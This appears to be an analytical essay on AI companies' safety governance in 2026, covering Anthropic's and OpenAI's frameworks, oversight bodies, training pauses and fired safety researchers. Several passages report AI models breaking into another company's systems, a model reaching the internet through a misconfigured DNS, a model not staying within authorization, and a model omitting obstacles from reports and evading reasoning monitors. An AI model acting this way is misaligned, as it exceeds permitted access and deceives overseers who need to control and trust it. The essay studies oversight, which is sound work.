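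Anthropic's main justification is that it can't make the world safe by itself. The 10% figure in the example depends on a declaration preventing all the harm. Suppose a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, so that Anthropic's declaration would prevent only 1 of the 10 units of harm. Declaring would then only break even for society, even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold. Anthropic also argues that a pause could do harm, because careful developers would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research or influence others. This argument is hard to dismiss, but every developer can make it at the same time by pointing to the others.

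In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it can revise and on which it grades itself. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programmes. Anthropic set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and only moderate confidence of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing the system's results with those of reward programmes run between April and September. This is some evidence that an achievable public goal can motivate a company even without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic judged its own success. Other goals, such as launching research projects on ambitious forms of security, were easier to meet.

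Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover models used only internally if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and acknowledge a high risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives eight separate claims to support the argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic then lists ways the argument could fail, including that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

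Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in such a report, because nobody has to prove that the company has met a standard. The report can describe a high risk without automatically stopping anything.

Some stronger duties remain, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
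| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

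The promises to delay will rarely apply in a close race. If each of four competitors has an independent 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 24%. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. Anthropic also has to judge this from what its competitors disclose, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a condition applies. Since version 3.1, it has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

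### Broken promise or honest correction?

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop. Critics of the change recalled employees telling them that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and some said that people had chosen careers partly because of it. They argued that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision, that he had never expected companies to pause alone, and that he had hoped such policies would lead to regulation. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI also faults the company, concluding that it failed to correct that impression.

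Both accounts can be largely true. Anthropic had written exceptions into the policy and had benefited from the trust of people who didn't expect it to use them.

Another criticism is about who exercises the new discretion. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the founders whose wealth depends on the share price, and Karnofsky is married to another founder, Daniela Amodei. Neither fact shows that they argued in bad faith. But if pressure on the company could distort judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could also distort judgements about whether the thresholds were reasonable.

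GovAI's analysis is useful because its writers changed their minds. At first they reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They didn't expect the same effect from a risk report that described an unacceptable risk and then justified a release.

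GovAI became more positive about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause after comparing the company's options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI preferred this last option because it already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a promise that a company won't keep gives people false confidence.

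That comparison leaves out the option of keeping an expensive duty but letting someone else decide when it applies. In the example, an outside judge with no stake in the company would declare a crossing at 10%. The company would no longer have a reason to interpret its evidence generously, but it might still avoid tests whose results it would have to share. Competitors would also remain a problem unless the same judge could bind them too.

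GovAI thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. It also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. And it argued that a company that says competition prevents it from pausing should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation that includes limits on how fast companies may automate AI research. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't specify what evidence would persuade him.

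### Anthropic declares a threshold crossed

Anthropic soon provided a partial test of Karnofsky's argument. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, nine days before the listing, Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold.

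The threshold has been difficult to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its previous pace, probably because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

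Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to include doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in February, when the median employee in its survey estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100%. Anthropic ruled out this reading in version 3.1, and it had a good reason, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. By autumn, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

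That figure of 1.9 came from an 11-week investigation by METR, which gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even with extensive access to internal data, its researchers couldn't tell whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already met its definition of dramatic acceleration. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic announced its decision five days later.

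The announcement supports the claim that companies admit danger more readily when doing so burdens them less. Under the older rules, the equivalent threshold would have called for security that Karnofsky thought impossible without a long pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists mostly of work it had already begun, such as ambitious security projects and better records of its internal AI development, along with the jailbreak system it had finished in October. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met just before the most important share sale in its history.

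But other things had changed besides what Anthropic would lose by declaring. METR's findings would have made silence look bad, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. Anthropic may also have reached its decision independently. On the day METR published, the co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

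It is also unclear how much the declaration changed. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before the declaration, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Several duties in version 3.4 apply only to a model that has crossed the threshold or soon will. Anthropic could therefore admit that AI was dramatically accelerating its research without admitting that any model on sale required the strictest treatment.

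### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

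The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI has to keep its stricter safeguards unless it can show that a competitor has behaved badly. Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are behaving well. So when the evidence is unclear, OpenAI must keep its safeguards while Anthropic may proceed, at least on paper. (Anthropic's 2024 exception was closer to OpenAI's.) Both clauses could gradually lower standards, because a company that needs only to be somewhat safer than a careless competitor can lower its safeguards each time the competitor does.

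August 2026 brought the hardest case so far for the theory that expensive duties stop companies from admitting danger.

### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

Burdensome safety duties don't always keep a company silent about danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for it, which was on paper one of the most burdensome duties any AI company had imposed on itself. This gave OpenAI a reason to rate GPT-6 Astra only High in cybersecurity, but it announced in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and confirmed the Critical rating in September.

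Astra's successful attacks in testing were strong evidence, which partly explains this. In the example, a company that is almost certain of a crossing will declare one as long as the duty costs less than its own share of the harm. But strong evidence doesn't fully explain the August announcement, because OpenAI made it after only a few days of testing, while it was still uncertain. A company that waited for 50% confidence might have said nothing until the tests were finished.

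OpenAI may also have expected to bear an unusually large share of any harm. In July, its models had broken into another company's systems, so customers and governments were already watching for a second attack. Investigators can often trace a cyberattack within days but might never establish that a model helped someone design a pathogen. If a company expects to bear half the harm instead of a fifth, its threshold in the example falls from 50% to 20%.

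The duty turned out to be much less burdensome than it looked. OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate, and therefore when the halt would end. It continued testing while it paused other work, and it released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. The delay set OpenAI back in a close race, but far less than a halt that might last for years would have. OpenAI could admit the danger partly because it controlled what would happen next.

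Astra therefore disproves the simplest version of the theory, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's old dilemma, in which the evidence of danger was ambiguous and the company saw no way to fulfil its duty. Suppose OpenAI's tests had left it 30% confident that a model was Critical, and the necessary safeguards would have taken two years to build. If OpenAI had rated the model High, outsiders would probably never have heard about the case, because the company could have published the rating without the 30% estimate.

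## Internal bodies that can stop or delay a model

Some people inside OpenAI would have known about that 30% estimate, including the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Whether they could have changed the rating depends on their formal powers and on how much executives rely on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people or committees who review dangerous models, but many of these reviewers can only advise.

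### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group has considerable influence over what the company examines. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. The group's chair makes any final decisions the group needs. But the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and the chief executive can decide without those recommendations and also controls the resources for safety work.

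Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who overruled the group would therefore find it hard to hide this from colleagues, but might still hide it from the public.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters's September 2024 report, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The 2025 framework is vaguer, since it gives the power to reverse a decision to the board rather than the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds another board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee risk for European purposes. They and the Safety and Security Committee see any material change to that document.

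At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic gave that job to co-founder Jared Kaplan in October 2024. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report, along with any criticisms from staff, only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, it may still argue that its own models add little to that risk. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a real check, but the chief executive and the officer can influence whether it applies, because they approve the reasoning in the report. If they justified a release by arguing that the risk is low, they would need nobody else's approval.

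Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have its greatest power indirectly, through the board. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, intending it to elect a majority of the board within four years. A board can replace a chief executive, though that would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to follow. According to a Google responsibility report (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements these reviews. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two more bodies. DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility jointly lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research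 and projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council.

According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, DeepMind can't deploy a model broadly until a designated internal body has approved a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. As written, this rule gives the body more power than an advisory role would. But the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section of the April 2026 framework "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

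| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions | The leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair; the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft and criticise the risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, which must approve the report if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | The policy calls the officer a designated member of staff without naming who chooses; the trust elects some of the directors |
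| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council, AGI Safety Council | Launch Review forum | Google's and Alphabet's leaders, as owners; the AGI Futures Council's power to overrule is unclear | Unclear, though executives lead the councils |

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. Operating teams are the first line, because they take risks in their daily work and have to control them. The second line is a risk function that sets standards, checks whether the operating teams follow them and challenges their judgements. The third line is internal auditors, who examine whether the other two are doing their jobs. They are company employees but report to the board instead of the managers whose work they inspect.

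Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Suppose a research team is training an AI model that can attack computer systems. The researchers have to keep it inside its test environment. Evaluators outside that team decide how to test its abilities and tell the executives whether the safeguards look adequate. An auditor then picks some of the tests and compares the evaluators' report with the original logs. She might find that they planned 60 tests, ran 45 and mentioned only the 45. She doesn't need to be a better hacker than they are to find this, and she can tell the directors without asking the chief executive first.

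In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, inform the board more accurately about risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. They would help in the earlier reporting example, where an executive could keep audits too rare to make an evaluator admit a danger. Internal auditors check routinely, so the board doesn't have to suspect anyone before an audit takes place.

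Schuett also accepted that internal audit creates friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. It would be easy to build an audit department that checks whether every form is signed but not whether the tests were any good.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework creates a complete third line for safety decisions. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of the company's security controls, but not of the advisory group's judgements about risk. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's staff can also report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at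 least one board member.

The second line isn't fully separate from management either. Anthropic's officer interprets the policy, oversees its use and approves releases under it, so he may have to judge his own decisions. Outsiders can't be sure how OpenAI has organised its risk function. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

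### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks provide better evidence than AI companies on whether a strong second line reduces risk, because there are more of them and they disclose more. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used data on large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They examined whether a bank's risk managers had the standing to restrain its traders and lenders, which a bank's rulebook doesn't reveal.

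They therefore collected facts that indicate standing: whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether this person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and whether it met more often than such committees usually did. They combined these measures into a single risk management index.

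Ellul and Yerramilli measured extreme risk as a bank's average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks with a higher index before the 2007–08 crisis had lower extreme risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year went with lower extreme risk in the next.

It is hard to tell whether the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well without the officer. Suppose 50 banks have cautious chief executives and each lose 10% in a crisis, while 50 have bold ones and each lose 30%. Forty of the cautious banks have powerful risk officers, but ten of the bold ones do. Even if the officers have no effect, banks with powerful officers lose 14% on average and the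 others lose 26%.

The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger officer to manage it. That would make strong officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks, such as a long tradition of caution. The results could still be biased if a new chief executive changed the lending policy and the risk officer's status in the same year.

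The study is still useful for AI companies, mainly because it suggests what to look for. A head of safety who earns a tenth of what the head of product earns and meets the board twice a year probably has less influence than her title implies. But researchers couldn't repeat the study on AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they have no record of near-catastrophes comparable to the bad market days that researchers can measure at banks every year.

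### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

The clearest case of formal power that failed in practice is that of OpenAI's board in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Yet within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

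Employees brought this about when more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement, and they never gave the staff a detailed explanation that might have persuaded them.

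The evidence that this was a defeat for safety, as people often describe it, is mixed. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI, and the company's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular danger prompted them to act.

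A narrower power, such as delaying a model, may be easier to use. If the Safety and Security Committee delayed a model by a month, employees would lose far less than they feared losing in 2023, and few would resign over it. The committee would still need to learn about a problem in time to order the delay.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

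OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team agreed that the schedule had been tight but said there had been enough time to do the tests. The team member also said the company was reconsidering how it did them.

GPT-4o was much weaker than the models of 2026, and no catastrophe followed, so the conclusion may well have been right. The order of events is more troubling, because once executives have announced a date, an evaluator who wants another week has to justify the delay before she has the results that might justify it. Announcing a date first leaves the advisory group's formal powers unchanged but greatly reduces its real authority.

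OpenAI's 2025 framework still sets no minimum time for testing. A short test can reveal a danger even if it can't rule one out. For example, a few days of testing were enough to show that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, but wouldn't have been enough to show that it wasn't.

### Why OpenAI paused training in August and September

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026, and outsiders have to guess why from the timing and the company's own explanations. If staff judgement led to a slowdown, worrying test results should have come before the decision. If the company was reacting to a public incident, new measures should have followed quickly and addressed the weakness it exposed. The influence of expected regulation is harder to detect, but a company anticipating it might adopt measures that officials were likely to require, or cite its restraint when lobbying them.

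OpenAI took the first step straight after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. The incident is the best explanation for these restrictions.

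The causes of the August measures are less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests, and restarted it on 28 August. It gave the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as its main reasons, and added that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent.

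Staff judgement partly explains the pause. Evaluators found that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI's framework then required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the pause extended beyond Astra, probably because of the July break-in. OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. After July, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff presumably knew about the gap before July, but the company closed it only after the break-in.

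Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. However, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could have hurt OpenAI more than losing two weeks of training.

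The September pause began with an incident unknown to the public. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached the internet. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

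Staff judgement seems to best explain this pause, though the public incident in July made that judgement much easier. Nobody outside OpenAI was demanding a halt on 20 September, and the company could have protected its schedule by fixing the misconfiguration and stopping only the affected run. But without the July break-in, OpenAI might not have had the monitoring that caught the problem, or executives willing to stop so much work over it. The September incident may not have been the only cause either. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek trade magazine InfoCom, relays a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents.

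There is little direct evidence that expected regulation caused either pause, but OpenAI has since used its own pause to argue for common standards. It says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable safeguards, and that shared standards would prevent careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI may have paused partly to make this argument, or it may have realized only afterwards that the pause supported it.

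OpenAI's new procedures also gave more real authority to people far below the chief executive. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on the researchers' software.

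Under this rule, the teams can stop a model without proving that it is dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group has much higher status but no equivalent power over a release. The difference is partly because mistakenly stopping a run for an afternoon does little harm. A rule that halted a launch unless someone could disprove a suspected danger within half an hour would stop nearly every launch.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

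GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff judgement can stop a release, because no public incident involved that model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI decided after internal tests that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, gave British MPs a slightly different explanation, saying that the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't made enough progress on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

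The timing weakens the case somewhat. OpenAI confirmed the decision eight days after a model in training had reached the internet without permission, and releasing a model that tended to exceed its permissions would have been especially embarrassing that autumn. The decision also had some political value, since Duff Gordon cited it to MPs as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but this doesn't show that OpenAI made it for that reason.

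OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Under a consistent standard, the new model should have been clearly better in the respects that had kept its predecessor off the market. The published results are not very reassuring. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that OpenAI reported the model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

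This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either model that OpenAI released, and the company had strengthened its other safeguards by November. To judge whether the standard fell, outsiders would need all three models' results on the same tests and the standard that OpenAI applied in September.

They would also need to know who made the decision. The advisory group may have recommended against release and the chief executive agreed, or he may have decided before the group met. Even with a clear account of this case, they would learn little about how often executives reject such advice. Suppose two companies each consider releasing 20 models. At the first, the safety committee objects to one, and the chief executive withholds it. At the second, the committee objects to four, and the chief executive withholds one and releases three. Outsiders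 see that each company released 19 models and withheld one, although the second chief executive overruled three-quarters of the objections. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so it could publish the number of times its leadership has rejected the group's recommendations without revealing technical secrets.

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic's restraint is harder to assess because it involved parts of the training process, not a product that customers were expecting. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, it had cited its 186-page risk report as a reason not to pause its most capable models. Few readers of the earlier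 statement would have guessed the later one, but the two are compatible because Anthropic paused some kinds of training and not whole models.

Incidents are the most likely explanation for the August measures. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported that test versions of its models had reached other organisations' systems, and it paused the kinds of work in which this could happen again. Staff must have judged which environments were too risky, but the incidents gave them a strong reason to examine those environments.

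Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data.) According to InfoCom, the company said the decision was independent of any security incidents. If so, staff judgement is the best explanation, and the delay shows more impressive restraint than the August pause. But the only evidence is Anthropic's own statement, made during an autumn full of incidents and shortly after its chief executive had proposed laws to limit the pace of AI development. The delay also cost Anthropic less in the short term than withholding a finished model would have, because a model just starting training won't earn anything for months.

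These pauses don't show what the companies will do with their next models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside would look like restraint to the public, but employees could still use it for research. Anthropic itself told Axios that holding a system back from release doesn't eliminate the risks. If a model were kept inside, the committees' power over releases would matter much less than their power over internal use, which outsiders know far less about.

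## Objecting, resigning and reporting to outsiders

If a company keeps a dangerous model inside its laboratories, governments and the public will depend mostly on its employees to learn how it uses the model. An employee who thinks her company is making a mistake can object internally, resign, or tell outsiders. All three inform principals who might not otherwise find out, but they reach different people and convey different amounts of detail.

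### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice".

Objecting conveys more detail than resigning. An evaluator who objects to a release can show her manager the log that worries her and propose a test that would settle the matter. Objecting works best when the manager has the power to act and would find her hard to replace. If he already knows about the problem and prefers to ignore it, more detail won't help.

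Resigning conveys less than objecting internally. Executives learn that somebody was unhappy enough to leave, but perhaps not what would have kept her. Outsiders often learn even less, because a duty of confidentiality usually outlasts the job. But governments and the public never hear most internal objections, so a resignation may be their first sign that something is wrong. Threatening to resign is also powerful when many employees do it together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated this way without having to leave.

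Hirschman noticed that leaving ("exit") can weaken complaining ("voice"). Nigeria's railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained most effectively. Government money made up for the lost fares.

A safety team can lose its best critics in the same way. Suppose ten evaluators estimate the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The executive delays any model whose average estimate exceeds 25%, so this one, at 27.5%, is delayed. The two most worried evaluators then resign in protest. If the next model is equally dangerous and the remaining evaluators give the same estimates as before, the average falls to 17% and the executive releases it. The evaluator at 40% is now the most worried person on the team,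 and if she leaves too, the average falls to 14%.

When the most worried employees resign, those who remain are less worried on average. An executive could correct for this by remembering what the people who left believed, but only if he wanted to. Their colleagues should also treat a resignation as evidence, since someone who gives up a well-paid job over a danger probably believes in it. But people who stay have a motive to decide that the others overreacted, because otherwise they would have to justify staying. Departures can also bias opinion the other way. If the least worried evaluators get bored and move to product teams, the average level of concern among the remaining evaluators rises without any new evidence of danger.

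### The researchers OpenAI fired

Dismissal, like resignation, removes a critic from the company, and it may also silence remaining colleagues. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began over how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Since late 2024, many AI models have worked through problems in writing before they answer, which lets people check their reasoning for signs of misconduct. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to check it. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

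In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

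OpenAI let METR investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, did not want outsiders to see the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI named him to the team working with METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak talked with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

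On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he too was concerned about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called the three researchers to meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Greenblatt denies it. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

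The researchers say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them come from the Journal, from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and from Financial Express:

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation and believed he was following company policy |
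| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

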